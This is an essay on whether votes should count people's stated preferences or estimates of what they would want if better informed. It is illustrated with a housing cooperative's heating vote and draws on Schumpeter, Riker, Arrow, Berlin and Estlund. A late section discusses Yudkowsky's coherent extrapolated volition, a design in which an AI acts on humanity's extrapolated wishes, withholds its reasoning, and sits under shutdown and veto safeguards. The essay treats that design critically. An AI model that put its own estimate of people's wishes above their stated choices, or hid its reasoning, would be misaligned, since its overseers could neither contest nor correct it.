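Sugden and Bernheim still disagree about what counts as a misunderstanding. If Norma invests $100 at 5% a year for 14 years, she will get back about $198, but if she overlooks compound interest she may expect only $170. She may value the investment less when she reads the interest rate than when she reads the payout. Bernheim would treat the valuation based on the payout as the correct one. Sugden replies that the rate and the payout are equally good descriptions of the same investment, and that somebody untrained in finance may not be calculating either one. Bernheim seems right if Norma really expects $170, because then she is as mistaken as she was about the bananas. But the seller can correct that mistake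 by printing $198 on the form and letting her choose again.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to defend purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the odd psychology of a flawless reasoner inside the person, but it does not help the director, because always taking cake and always taking fruit are equally coherent.

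### Opportunity in place of corrected preference

Sugden proposes asking what people are able to choose instead of looking for their corrected preferences. His opportunity criterion holds that it is in a person's interest to have more options rather than fewer, whether or not her choices among them are consistent. He compares this with choosing a pension at 30. You do not know whether at 80 you will want a world cruise, a carer or a home for stray dogs, but you can already see that a larger pension is better. He addresses this advice to citizens thinking about what they want from their institutions, not to a planner who looks after them.

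On this view, Joe is better off with both dishes on the counter than with one. The criterion does not determine which should go at the front, since he can reach both either way. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call the proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient. In an earlier exchange, Dold and Mario Rizzo asked Sugden about a small German town where a new hypermarket adds to everyone's options, but residents may fear what it will do to their habits and tastes. Sugden grants that the same people might vote to protect the old shops and then drive to the hypermarket. He says his advice is for people as buyers and sellers, and he does not claim that what they want in the market has more authority than what they want as voters.

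### When the choice governs other people

At a lunch counter, Joe can take the cake and his neighbour can take the fruit. If the diners instead vote on one dish for everybody and cake wins, his neighbour gets cake too.

Mill did not include voting in the entitlement to make mistakes. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he described the vote as power over others, which the voter holds in trust, and compared it to a juror's verdict, in which personal wishes should play no part. Goodin makes the general point with the example of a driver who misjudges the distance to an oncoming car as he pulls out to pass a tractor. The driver is mistaken about his own interests, but his mistake also harms the people in the other car.

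Suppose that rule A wastes enough gas to cost each of the cooperative's 100 members 50 euros a year. If Ana wasted 50 euros on her own heating, she would pay for all of it, but if her vote decided the matter for A, she would pay only 50 of the 5,000 euros wasted each year. Her right to make mistakes with her own money does not extend to the other members' 4,950 euros. Jason Brennan builds on this kind of complaint in his competence principle, arguing that citizens have a right to competent decisions from those with power over them.

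The majority cannot solve the problem by attributing the mistake to the whole group, because 45 members voted against it. The economists Knut Wicksell and James Buchanan, on whom Sugden draws, wanted the public to provide shared goods only as far as the beneficiaries were willing to split the cost. That comes closer to respecting each person's right to decide for herself, but it nearly gives everyone a veto.

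The argument against paternalism still rules out one reason for changing a vote. The manager may not count Ana as voting for B on the ground that B would be better for *her*. If he says that B would be better for her neighbours, he is no longer being paternalistic, and she needs a different reply. She can reply that a manager who rewrites votes is also imposing his judgement, and any mistakes in it, on a hundred people, so Mill's point about power applies to him at least as much as to her. The argument from knowledge also still applies to part of the ballot, because Ana knows best how either rule would affect her evenings, though not how much gas the building would burn.

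Goodin's defence of correction depends on leaving votes uncorrected. He is willing to let officials overrule people's private choices because voters can dismiss officials who do it badly. If the same officials could replace the votes with what they thought informed voters would want, they would be judging their own performance.

The case against purification also applies to voting, but it raises a problem for raw preferences as well. Suppose that ten of the cooperative's members resemble Joe and tick whichever rule comes first on the ballot paper, while the other ninety favour A by 47 to 43. With A at the top, A wins by 57 to 43. With B at the top, B wins by 53 to 47. The ten have no settled preference between the rules, so a statistician has no truer vote to recover from them, and neither count shows what they want. The cooperative can deal with this, without deciding what the ten would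 prefer on reflection, by printing half the papers in each order and handing them out at random. On average, the ten will then split evenly and A will win by 52 to 48 because of the ninety who had a view.

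## Schumpeter, Riker and the modest view of what voting does

The ten members of the cooperative who tick whichever rule comes first have no preference about heating for a count to record. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that most voters are in roughly that position on most national questions, but he did not conclude that elections were pointless. His work is the main source of minimalism about democracy, the view that elections choose and remove rulers and need not express a popular will. A minimalist can count every vote exactly as cast, because the theory does not require voters to be wise.

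### Schumpeter on the common will

In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, Schumpeter attacked an idea he traced to the eighteenth century. The idea was that there is a common good every reasonable person can recognize, so reasonable people share a common will and elect representatives to carry it out.

Schumpeter answered that people disagree about ultimate values, and that no argument can settle these disagreements. For example, some Americans wanted their country to arm itself and fight around the world for what it thought right, while others wanted it to stay at home and work out its own problems. Even a shared goal would leave most policies unsettled, since people who all want health still disagree about vaccination. He saw no reason to expect that adding up people's separate wills would produce a common will if there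 was no common good to draw them together.

Schumpeter also thought a vote could miss what people would be content with. In 1801 Napoleon, ruling France as a military dictator, made a settlement with the pope that restored Catholic worship and kept the state's authority over the church. It was very popular. Schumpeter argued that the French could not have reached it democratically, because the anticlericals would never have conceded so much and the ardent Catholics would have demanded more. Both could accept it once Napoleon had imposed it. This is a good point about bargaining between hostile camps, but it proves less than Schumpeter wanted, since nobody asked the French to vote yes or no on the finished settlement.

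### Manufactured wishes

Schumpeter's more damaging claim was about individual voters. He thought people play bridge more intelligently than they discuss politics, because a bridge player has a definite task and soon suffers for each mistake. A citizen thinking about foreign policy belongs to an unworkable committee of the whole nation and suffers almost nothing for being wrong. Schumpeter did not blame poor schooling, since even a lawyer who examines every line of a brief will read political claims in the newspaper without that care.

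Schumpeter argued that groups pursuing their own interests can shape the popular will and, within wide limits, create it. He called the result a manufactured will and compared the methods to advertising. But he thought voters have less protection than consumers, because smokers eventually notice that a cigarette is bad, however appealing the advertisement, while the public can't try out a war at its leisure.

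Schumpeter thought people have fairly definite wishes about things they deal with directly. Housewives, he wrote, are not easily deceived about food, and a grocer can have a sensible opinion about street cleaning. Ana deals with her heating directly too, so his scepticism applies much more to a referendum on a treaty than to the cooperative's ballot. He also admitted that the line between genuine and manufactured wishes is hard to draw. Shoemakers, for example, may have helped to create the desire for shoes, but people now really want them.

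Schumpeter therefore defined democracy differently, as an arrangement for making political decisions in which individuals win the power to decide "by means of a competitive struggle for the people's vote". Voters produce a government and can remove it, but between elections their only control over it is normally the threat not to re-elect it. Manufactured opinion is no longer a problem on this definition, since leaders who compete for votes will naturally try to shape what voters want. The side with more support takes office, whatever the reasons for that support.

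Schumpeter's definition of democracy doesn't specify who gets a vote. Democracy Paradox's *Joseph Schumpeter* points out that Schumpeter left each society to decide who belongs to "the people" and allowed exclusions by wealth, religion and sex. The view that each member of a group has an equal claim to be counted therefore needs a separate argument.

### Why losers obey

Schumpeter defined democracy, but his definition leaves open why it is worth having. The philosopher Karl Popper answered that democracy is the only system in which citizens can get rid of their governments without bloodshed. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Przeworski asks how elections could have that effect, and he first considers a case in which nobody votes.

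Suppose two parties toss a coin for control of the government. The winner takes the larger share of what there is to distribute, up to a constitutional limit, and must toss again when its term ends. The result doesn't depend on policy, so the government has no electoral reason to behave well. Yet the parties may still keep the peace, because the loser may do better by waiting for a turn in office than by fighting, and the winner might start a war if it cancelled the next toss.

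In an invented example, the winner of each toss takes 70 million euros that term and the loser takes 30 million, and both parties value money next term at 80% of the same money now. With a fair coin, the loser can expect 30 million this term and an average of 50 million in every later term, which is worth 230 million in total. A war would give it an even chance of taking all 100 million every term, which is worth 250 million minus the cost of fighting, so it will obey if fighting would cost it more than 20 million. A government whose term is up can expect 250 million from another toss, or 250 million minus the cost from a war, so it has a reason to toss again if war costs anything. But if the coin favours the incumbent nine times in ten, waiting is worth only about 194 million to the loser, and war has to cost more than about 56 million for it to obey.

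Przeworski argues that the parties gamble, rather than divide everything permanently according to their strength, because no contract can cover every situation that might arise. Somebody has to decide the rest, and taking turns prevents a permanent ruler from using that power to weaken the other side until the bargain is worthless.

Real democracies vote instead of tossing coins, and Przeworski thinks voting adds information. An election shows roughly how many people are on each side, and therefore what would happen if the losers rebelled or the winners grabbed too much. Condorcet had already suggested that societies adopted majority rule to place authority where the force lay. Przeworski concedes that numbers are a poor guide to force once professionals fight the wars, but he thinks a vote still reveals who would resist and what they would resist.

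This reason for counting raw preferences doesn't depend on their quality. A party that has just lost needs to know how many actual people oppose it, whatever their prejudices and mistakes. If a statistician announced that the party would also have lost among fully informed voters, the party would learn nothing about its chances in a fight and would have little reason to wait patiently for the next estimate.

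Przeworski admits that elections do not keep the peace by themselves. The argument works only where losing is bearable and winning is possible. In the data he used, a democracy with an income per head below $1,000 a year had an expected life of about eight years, while none had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, at $6,055 (both in 1985 dollars). Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature.

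### Disliking a result and calling it undemocratic

More recently, Przeworski (2024), in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, contrasts minimalist conceptions of democracy with maximalist ones, which also require democracy to deliver something else of value, such as justice or equality. He objects to maximalism because people disagree about which values to include. He describes a French immigration law that restricts the rights of foreigners already living in the country, including children born there. In surveys, more than 70% of French people supported it. Przeworski calls the law racist and repulsive, but by the minimalist standard it is democratic, because a freely elected parliament passed it by the proper procedure.

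Przeworski reassures people on the losing side that their defeats are temporary. Many Americans thought the presidential election of 2000 was a disaster and the election of 2004 a worse one, but in 2008 the country elected Barack Obama. This is little comfort to a child who loses her rights in the meantime, particularly if neither she nor her parents can vote. Przeworski claims that voting can help a society handle its conflicts peacefully, but he doesn't claim that it makes the law any better.

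Minimalists still condemn some things that voters may want. A government that makes itself impossible to remove is acting undemocratically, however popular it is. Free elections also need rights of speech and association, neutral officials and the rule of law. Przeworski worries that a majority may keep supporting a government that gives it what it wants while taking away its power to choose another. He asks what should happen if people vote against democracy, and who should decide whether they have, but he has no easy answer. Minimalists who generally accept whatever voters prefer must therefore make an exception for preferences that would end free elections.

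### Three neighbours and a cycle

Schumpeter doubted whether voters know what they want. The American political scientist William Riker argued in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism* that there may be no such thing as what the majority wants, even if every voter knows exactly what she wants. If he was right, Horn's answer that a vote simply reports a wish is not enough.

Suppose three members of the cooperative's board have money for one project and rank the options like this:

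| | Ruth | Omar | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Roof | Lift | Garden |
| Middle | Lift | Garden | Roof |
| Worst | Garden | Roof | Lift |

Ruth and Petra prefer the roof to the lift, Ruth and Omar prefer the lift to the garden, and Omar and Petra prefer the garden to the roof. Each member's ranking is sensible, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whatever the board chooses, two of its three members would rather have something else.

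Mackie, in *Democracy Defended*, uses an example with the same structure to explain two kinds of manipulation, one of which is agenda control. If Petra chairs the meeting, she can put the roof against the lift and then the winner against the garden. The roof wins the first vote, and the garden, her favourite, wins the second. Ruth or Omar could have done the same as chair by keeping their own favourite back until the last round.

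If Ruth sees what Petra is up to, she can defend herself by voting strategically for the lift in the first round, although she prefers the roof. The lift then beats the roof and the garden in turn, so Ruth gets her second choice instead of her last. But anybody who reads the minutes will see that the lift beat both its rivals by two votes to one and conclude that it was the majority's clear favourite, when two of the three members preferred the roof to the lift.

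### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule would not remove the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking can meet all five of the conditions that Dowding (2006) sets out in *Can Populism Be Defended?*. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. The group ranking must be consistent, with no cycles. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must rank x above y. How the group ranks x against y must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, there must be no dictator whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

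Majority voting between pairs of options fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving points for each place in a voter's ranking, but it breaks the independence condition. In another of Mackie's examples, with the letters changed, 51 voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z, 35 rank them Z, Y, X, and 14 rank them Y, Z, X. A majority puts X first, but with two points for a first place and one for a second, Y wins with 114 points to 102 for X and 84 for Z. If the 51 then decide they prefer Z to Y, Y drops to 63 points and falls behind X, though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

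Riker concluded that every election result depends on both the voting method and what people want, and that we usually can't tell how much the method contributes. He called election results arbitrary, meaning, as Dowding explains, that they can't be trusted to reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they are random. Riker used "populism" for the belief that results can be trusted in this way, and that what the people want should therefore be policy. He proposed instead a "liberal" view, in which elections only need to let voters remove officials. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes Riker's description of the resulting form of democracy as an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

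This does not strengthen the case for replacing raw preferences with better-informed ones. Arrow's conditions, like May's for majority rule, do not depend on how much voters know. If the statistician from the heating vote estimated how Ruth, Omar and Petra would rank the projects after a month of study, the estimated rankings could also form a cycle, and whoever turned them into a decision would have the same opportunities Petra had.

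### Mackie's reply

Gerry Mackie helped found and lead a cooperative movement of forestry workers before he became a political scientist, and the models he studied in graduate school bore no relation to his experience of democratic politics. He does not dispute that voting cycles are possible, but he argues that harmful ones are rare.

Many early calculations of how often cycles occur assumed that every possible ranking is equally common among voters. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, points out that this assumption makes cycles as likely as they can be. If rankings depart from it even slightly, cycles become less likely as the number of voters grows. People who live in the same country and want peace and prosperity will have rankings that are at least somewhat alike. He cites studies of real electorates that found cycles absent or trivial, and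 others that found the common voting rules mostly gave the same results when applied to voters' actual preferences. He also accuses Riker of wrongly inferring that, because any particular vote may have been manipulated without our noticing, all of them could have been.

Riker relied heavily on American history. In 1846 President Polk asked Congress for money to begin acquiring the northern half of Mexico. Northern Democrats proposed an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery in the new lands. Riker saw the Proviso as an early attempt to break up the dominant coalition by creating a cycle, and Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860 as the attempt that succeeded. Mackie rejects this history in *Democracy Defended*, including in its chapter on the Proviso, *Unmanipulating the manipulation*.

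The election of 1860 shows how much guesswork such a claim needs. Lincoln won about 40% of the popular vote, Stephen Douglas 29%, John Breckinridge 18% and John Bell 13%. Riker estimated that Douglas would have beaten Lincoln in a straight contest, that Lincoln would have beaten Bell, and that Bell would have beaten Douglas. But ballots recorded only first choices, and there were no opinion polls. Even if every Breckinridge voter preferred Bell to Douglas, Bell would have started with only 31% and needed nearly half of Lincoln's supporters. They were overwhelmingly northerners, and Bell was a slaveholder from Tennessee. Some of Lincoln's supporters may have disliked Douglas even more, but if too few did, Douglas would have beaten each of his rivals one at a time and there was no cycle. In that case the majority had a definite preference, and the fault lay in a voting method that chose someone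 whom most voters liked less than another candidate.

There is better evidence of a cycle in Romania's 2009 presidential election, which Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014) describes in *Empirical social choice*. Traian Basescu beat Mircea Geoana in the final round by 50.33% to 49.66%. Campaign polls that matched the leading candidates in pairs suggested that Crin Antonescu, who was eliminated in the first round, would have beaten Basescu but lost to Geoana. Warren Smith analysed the polls and put the chance of at least one cycle in the electorate's preferences at over 99%. So cycles do occur among mass voters, and an ordinary election can fail to reveal them.

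Ingham thinks Mackie's reply also misses the most important cases. When a group divides a budget, the possible options are practically infinite, and the surveys that Mackie cites covered only short lists. Suppose three towns are dividing 90 million euros by majority vote. If each gets 30 million, two of them can agree to take 45 million each. The town left with nothing can then offer one of those two 60 million and keep 30 million for itself. Whatever the division, two towns can always find another that both prefer. Mackie had cited experiments in which committees settled on stable decisions as evidence against this kind of theorem. Ingham replies that the theorems are about what people prefer, and that a committee can stick to a decision even though a majority would have preferred something else.

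Mackie also answers that decisions tend to land near the middle of what voters want, especially when voters think ahead. If different majorities would each prefer a slightly different budget, nobody loses much when the process stops. This seems a fair reply for most legislation, but it doesn't work when the only question is who gets the money, as Mackie more or less concedes. In such cases he relies on the observation that some legislatures share money out widely, perhaps because their members care about fairness.

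The dispute doesn't arise in the cooperative's vote between rules A and B. Majority preferences can't form a cycle with only two options, and if 55 of 100 members prefer A, a majority prefers A to B. But somebody chose which two rules went on the ballot. If the board had included a third, majority preferences might have formed a cycle, and leaving one rule off the ballot would then have decided the result.

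### Dismissing the board and choosing the heating

If Riker is right, the members should elect a board to decide about the heating and remove it when they are dissatisfied. Nobody needs to ask whether Ana has read her meter before she votes to keep or remove the board. The board may not correct her ballot either, because it would then be judging its own performance, like Goodin's officials. But if the board adopts rule B after a poll shows that 55 members prefer A, it has not defied the popular will, because on this theory there is no popular will.

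Under minimalism, therefore, raw preferences decide who governs but have very little authority over what the government does. A politician may follow the polls to stay in office, but the theory does not oblige her to. Riker wanted other restraints besides elections, and in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he named inherited constitutional limits as the main defence against populist excesses. Schumpeter was more of a majoritarian. According to Przeworski's *Kelsen and Schumpeter on Democracy* (2022), he did not rely on special institutions to restrain the majority, and seems to have expected it to restrain itself so that the minority would keep accepting the rules.

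The power to dismiss governments probably doesn't amount to much by itself either. Ingham imagines a country where anyone may stand for office but only members of a privileged class ever do. The candidates all sincerely share the same view of good policy, most citizens reject it, and the candidates would rather lose than compromise. Voters can remove any government they like, but they will always get another just like it. By Riker's standard, this country is a well-functioning democracy. Dowding defends Riker by arguing that elections need only make bad politicians somewhat more likely than good ones to lose their jobs. That is a reasonable hope where voters have alternatives, but in Ingham's country they have nobody better to elect. If they complain that they never get the policies they want, they are appealing to the will of the people, which Riker called meaningless.

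Ingham draws the opposite lesson from Riker's mathematics. Even if there is no popular will, citizens who vote on a policy themselves still control it in a straightforward sense, because any majority can block a proposal by voting against it. If 55 members of the cooperative vote down rule B, the cooperative does not get rule B, whether or not their votes express a group will. So the heating vote has some authority even on Riker's premises. That authority comes from the members' power to decide, and the vote would lose it if somebody else filled in their ballots.

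## Who may say what people would want after reflection

Someone who fills in Ana's ballot for her can deny that he is overruling her. He can say that she would choose B if she understood her heating, so he is only carrying out her own wishes. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) explains how a modest claim of this kind can end up justifying almost anything.

### From "you would agree" to "you already agree"

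Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the area within which nobody interferes with a person, from positive liberty, being one's own master. He thought positive liberty was easier to abuse because it suggests a divided person. People sometimes feel like slaves to their passions, so they come to think of reason as their true self and of everything else as something to discipline. The true self can then be identified with a church, a class or a nation that claims to express the real will of all its members.

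The argument that Berlin attacked has three steps, and the manager of the cooperative could take all of them. First he says that Ana would not resist rule B if she were rational and knew what he knows. Next he says that, deep down, she is already aiming at B, whatever she says or does. Finally, he says that only this deeper self counts, so he can ignore the Ana who ticked A.

The first step is harmless and may well be true. Berlin accepted that coercing people is sometimes justifiable for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom*, a commentary on the passage, gives the example of putting fluoride in drinking water whether or not the population wants it. An official who does that is overriding people's wishes for their own good, and has to defend the decision on those terms.

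The fallacy is the second step, which treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation". An official who takes that step no longer has any coercion to justify, since nobody can be forced into something he has already chosen. The third step then follows easily, and Berlin thought it had allowed rulers to bully and torture people in the name of their real selves.

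Berlin did not claim that the idea of positive liberty must lead to this. He noted that negative liberty can be abused in the same way, if the person whom nobody may interfere with is taken to be the "real" man within. In later remarks that the Open University quotes, he called positive liberty a valid universal goal and said that its abuse was a matter of historical record, with Nazi and communist leaders in mind. His argument therefore doesn't prove that every estimate of informed preferences leads to tyranny.

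A manager can also avoid the fallacy by saying openly that Ana wants A, that she would want B if she knew more, and that the cooperative should count what she would want. Berlin has not refuted that position. But the manager can no longer claim to be obeying Ana, so he needs another reason for the members to accept his estimate in place of her vote.

### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2008) argues in *Democratic Authority* that knowing better does not give someone a right to rule, even though it is the obvious reason for letting one person say what others would want after reflection. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them, but his reply to such people is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to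 operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical training, and most people have never consented to their government.

Estlund illustrates the point with religion. Suppose that one religion is true and that its followers therefore know how everyone ought to live. If knowledge gave people authority, an atheist would have to accept these believers as his rulers, even though he doesn't believe they know this. Estlund concludes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to the people subject to it. But he gives no moral weight to objections based on some points of view, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others.

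This exception qualifies Estlund's defense of raw preferences. He thinks there is a truth about which points of view to disqualify, whatever anyone believes. He may be right, but a government that applied the test would need someone to decide which ones to disqualify, and Estlund's question to the expert would apply to that person too.

His objection would be much weaker if the members had voted in advance to be bound by the manager's estimates, much as a patient agrees to an operation. But then the manager's authority would come from a raw vote, and the members could presumably withdraw it with another.

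The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by an elite with superior knowledge and virtue "guardianship". His *Democracy and its critics* (1989) has a chapter setting out the idea and another criticizing it. In an essay drawn from his work on the control of nuclear weapons, Dahl says guardians would need the moral knowledge to recognize the public good, the instrumental knowledge to achieve it, and virtue, meaning the will and the capacity to pursue it.

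Anyone who estimates informed preferences needs much the same qualities. A statistician may have the instrumental knowledge, such as exactly how metering affects gas use. But her training doesn't help her with the partly moral question of whether the members ought to hear about the retired man's bill before they decide. She also needs enough virtue to publish an estimate she dislikes.

Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, discusses two more of Dahl's arguments: that an elite that knows the moral truth might not act on it unless the people control it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects both and concludes that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Dahl could accept that conclusion and still ask how to find these people. Mill raises the same problem in a passage that Estlund quotes,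 where he says that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight, but "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is". The members could choose their own estimator, but then a raw vote decides who is wise, and if the estimator appoints himself instead, they have no protection against his mistakes.

### Where the discretion lies

An estimate of informed preferences looks like a measurement, but somebody has to make several choices before there is anything to measure.

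One question is what to inform people about. As Grill pointed out, there are endless facts a person could learn. Ana's meter reading is an obvious one to include, but so could be her neighbours' bills, the building's carbon emissions or the likely price of gas in ten years. All are relevant, and they may lead her to different preferences.

The estimator also needs a model of how people's preferences would change. She might use regression to compare members who know their readings with otherwise similar members who don't. Or she might assume that people vote for the option that saves them money once they know which one it is. Either method could predict that Ana would prefer B, although she still preferred A after an evening with her neighbours.

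There is also no natural point at which people have thought enough. Someone who changes their mind after an evening's discussion may change it back a month later.

Finally, the estimator must decide how to treat people whose views do not settle. Suppose she estimates that 46 members would favour A and 44 would favour B, while the other ten would go either way depending on which argument they heard first. In the actual vote, two of the ten chose A and eight chose B. She could reasonably leave the ten out, in which case A wins by 46 to 44, or count their actual votes, in which case B wins by 52 to 48.

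The choice of information can reverse a result just as easily. In the cooperative's actual vote, 55 members favoured A and 45 favoured B. Suppose one statistician estimates that if members knew their own bills, twelve of A's supporters would switch to B and four of B's would switch to A, so B would win 53 to 47. Another statistician thinks that people deciding for each other should know each other's bills as well. He estimates that seven of those 53 would then return to A, because B would be so hard on members at home all day. A would then win 54 to 46.

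A later vote could not show which statistician was right, because it would show what members want in their actual circumstances, while the estimates concern circumstances that never came about. Suppose the cooperative adopts B and votes again a year later. If 54 members choose A, the second statistician will feel vindicated, but the first can reply that most members still have not looked at their meters. If 53 choose B, the second can reply that members have got used to B and still know nothing about their neighbours' bills.

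The statisticians can test part of their work by giving the information to 20 randomly chosen members and checking whether they change their minds as the model predicted. The test would not show whether the information should include the neighbours' bills, because the decision to include them was not a prediction. The cooperative could instead inform all 100 members and let them vote, so that it would not need an estimate.

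Whether to consider the neighbours' bills is a political question that the cooperative was supposed to decide, but in the estimate it has become a technical setting. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, finds the same complaint in Berlin's writing. In Berlin's view, technocrats put a hypothetical self before the actual one, and so turn political problems into technical ones about how to reach ends they have already assumed.

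### Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligent AI should do if its programmers knew how to make it pursue a chosen goal. He proposed that it should do what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions, which he called coherent extrapolated volition.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but that his "volition" is for box B, since he would ask for B if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky defines humanity's volition as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", came closer to our ideals of ourselves, and had spent longer growing up together.

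Each part of the definition makes a different correction. Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's about the boxes, and thinking faster gives people the better plans they would have found with another week to think. Being more the people we wished we were matters if Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would then follow that hope instead of his wish to kill. Growing up together is included because people develop through contact with others, so the AI should not model each person as if he had made all his decisions alone.

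The AI is to act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to weigh wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people held them, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to do less on the basis of a person's extrapolated wishes the more unpredictable they were, the more they contradicted each other, and the harder they would be to explain to the person as she is now. It should be more willing to prevent things than to bring them about.

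Yudkowsky added several safeguards. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should fail visibly and shut down. If people would not want to be governed by their extrapolated wishes, it should replace itself with something they would prefer. Before the final launch, the programmers could switch the system off but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the first attempt failed, they could try other definitions, but only about three in total, because otherwise they could keep trying until they got a result they liked.

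Yudkowsky was aware of the danger Berlin described. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought an AI called for different precautions, because the rule for humans is based on how badly they predict each other and how much they like to interfere in other people's lives. Even if an AI has neither fault, programmers must still define what it should predict. Yudkowsky admitted this when he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also thought that different starting definitions might lead to different stable outcomes, and he did not mind which one humanity got as long as it was a nice place to live, though people who would have preferred another outcome might object strongly.

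Yudkowsky, too, partly took Berlin's second step. He said that the AI's conclusions would have "no moral authority" and that he would feel no obligation to adopt them, which a ruler who speaks for people's real selves would not say. But he claimed that his proposal kept humanity in charge of its own destiny, which is true only if what people would want after extrapolation already counts as their will. He also thought the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies instead of deferring to it. The motive is respectful, but someone who objected would have no reasoning to examine.

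### Second thoughts about extrapolation

Yudkowsky later became much more doubtful that anyone could carry out the plan. Arbital's later account of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns against trying it with the first advanced AI, partly because even phrases like "know more" seem "complicated and value-laden". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky called the plan unworkable on a first try because what the developers would have to teach the AI was too strange and complicated.

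Arbital also describes a problem with checking the result. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI and looked at its plans, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and overruled it. But if they had resolved not to look, a programming error could have destroyed them. Another worry is that, even after extrapolation, 90% of humanity might want something monstrous, such as a right to keep artificial people as slaves. Arbital suggests approving or rejecting the result according to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. This might prevent an atrocity, but it would give a veto to idealized versions of the people who happened to build the AI.

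In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note accepting a criticism by Thomas Cederborg. It concerned one way of combining people's extrapolated wishes, in which their representatives bargain, and if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If any other dictator would create a heaven, then the value of failing to agree, for everybody outside the 1%, is

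0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, which counts as zero. The 99% would therefore do better to let the 1% have everything, provided the 1% did not create the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from a random dictator, and added that trying to implement the whole proposal "probably wasn't a good move" for humans at their present level of intelligence. Another bargaining rule might avoid this disaster, but giving everyone the same chance of being dictator could have handed the entire future to the cruellest 1%, even though it sounds fair.

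Kazeev and Phan object more generally that the proposal still uses what humanity would want as the test of what is correct, so it requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They would rather hold AI systems to fixed standards such as accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which developers can check against something other than preferences. Yet they defend these standards as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. This is also a claim about reflective preferences, though far more modest than Yudkowsky's.

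### Who sets the ballot

The best reply for idealization is that counting raw preferences also depends on someone's decisions. Before anyone votes, somebody has to choose the question, the options and the electorate, and each of these choices can change the result. The wording of a question can affect the answers. Petra could get her garden by arranging the order of the votes, and the cooperative's board could keep a popular third rule off the ballot.

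The electorate is the hardest of the three to justify. A reader commenting on the Arbital page points out that one could give equal weight to everyone now alive, weight people by their present influence, or include the dead or future generations, and doubts that any of these is the obvious choice. Defenders of raw preferences have the same difficulty, and they cannot settle it by holding a vote because somebody would first have to decide who could take part.

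Raw counts can also be hard to inspect. Kazeev and Phan observe that when developers say they have aligned an AI with people's aggregate preferences, they mean the preferences of whichever people they happened to sample within their annotation budgets. Kazeev and Phan also say that explicit methods can be easier to inspect and contest than the norms implicit in RLHF. This seems right. If a statistician published her model and listed every fact she had assumed people would learn, outsiders could criticize her work more easily than a count of answers from anonymous raters.

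But even when the aim is to estimate what people would want after reflection, someone still has to choose the question, the options and the electorate, as in a raw count. Both of the cooperative's statisticians took all three from the ballot and then made further choices of their own. Yudkowsky also had to choose an electorate, and he chose the people now alive. In a real discussion, better-informed members might notice that the board had left out a good option, but an estimate that covered only A and B would never reveal it.

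The powers behind a raw count are also easier to contest, at least when people use them in public. Ana can read the ballot paper and see that rule C is missing. If she proposes adding it, the cooperative can count how many members agree with her, as it would in any other vote. She can object to a published estimate too, but then somebody has to decide whether her objection is informed. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough, but in his design the AI's extrapolation would determine when they had reached that point.

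This advantage disappears if the board discards rule C at a private meeting, or if nobody outside the company knows whose answers trained a chatbot. A defender of raw preferences should therefore also want a public agenda, a right to propose options and a published account of who took part. These would not give a vote to a subtenant whom the cooperative excludes, but she at least knows that she has no vote and can complain about it. Ana, by contrast, could see her name among the people counted and never learn that the manager had counted her as supporting B.

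## Small deliberating panels as stand-ins for the public

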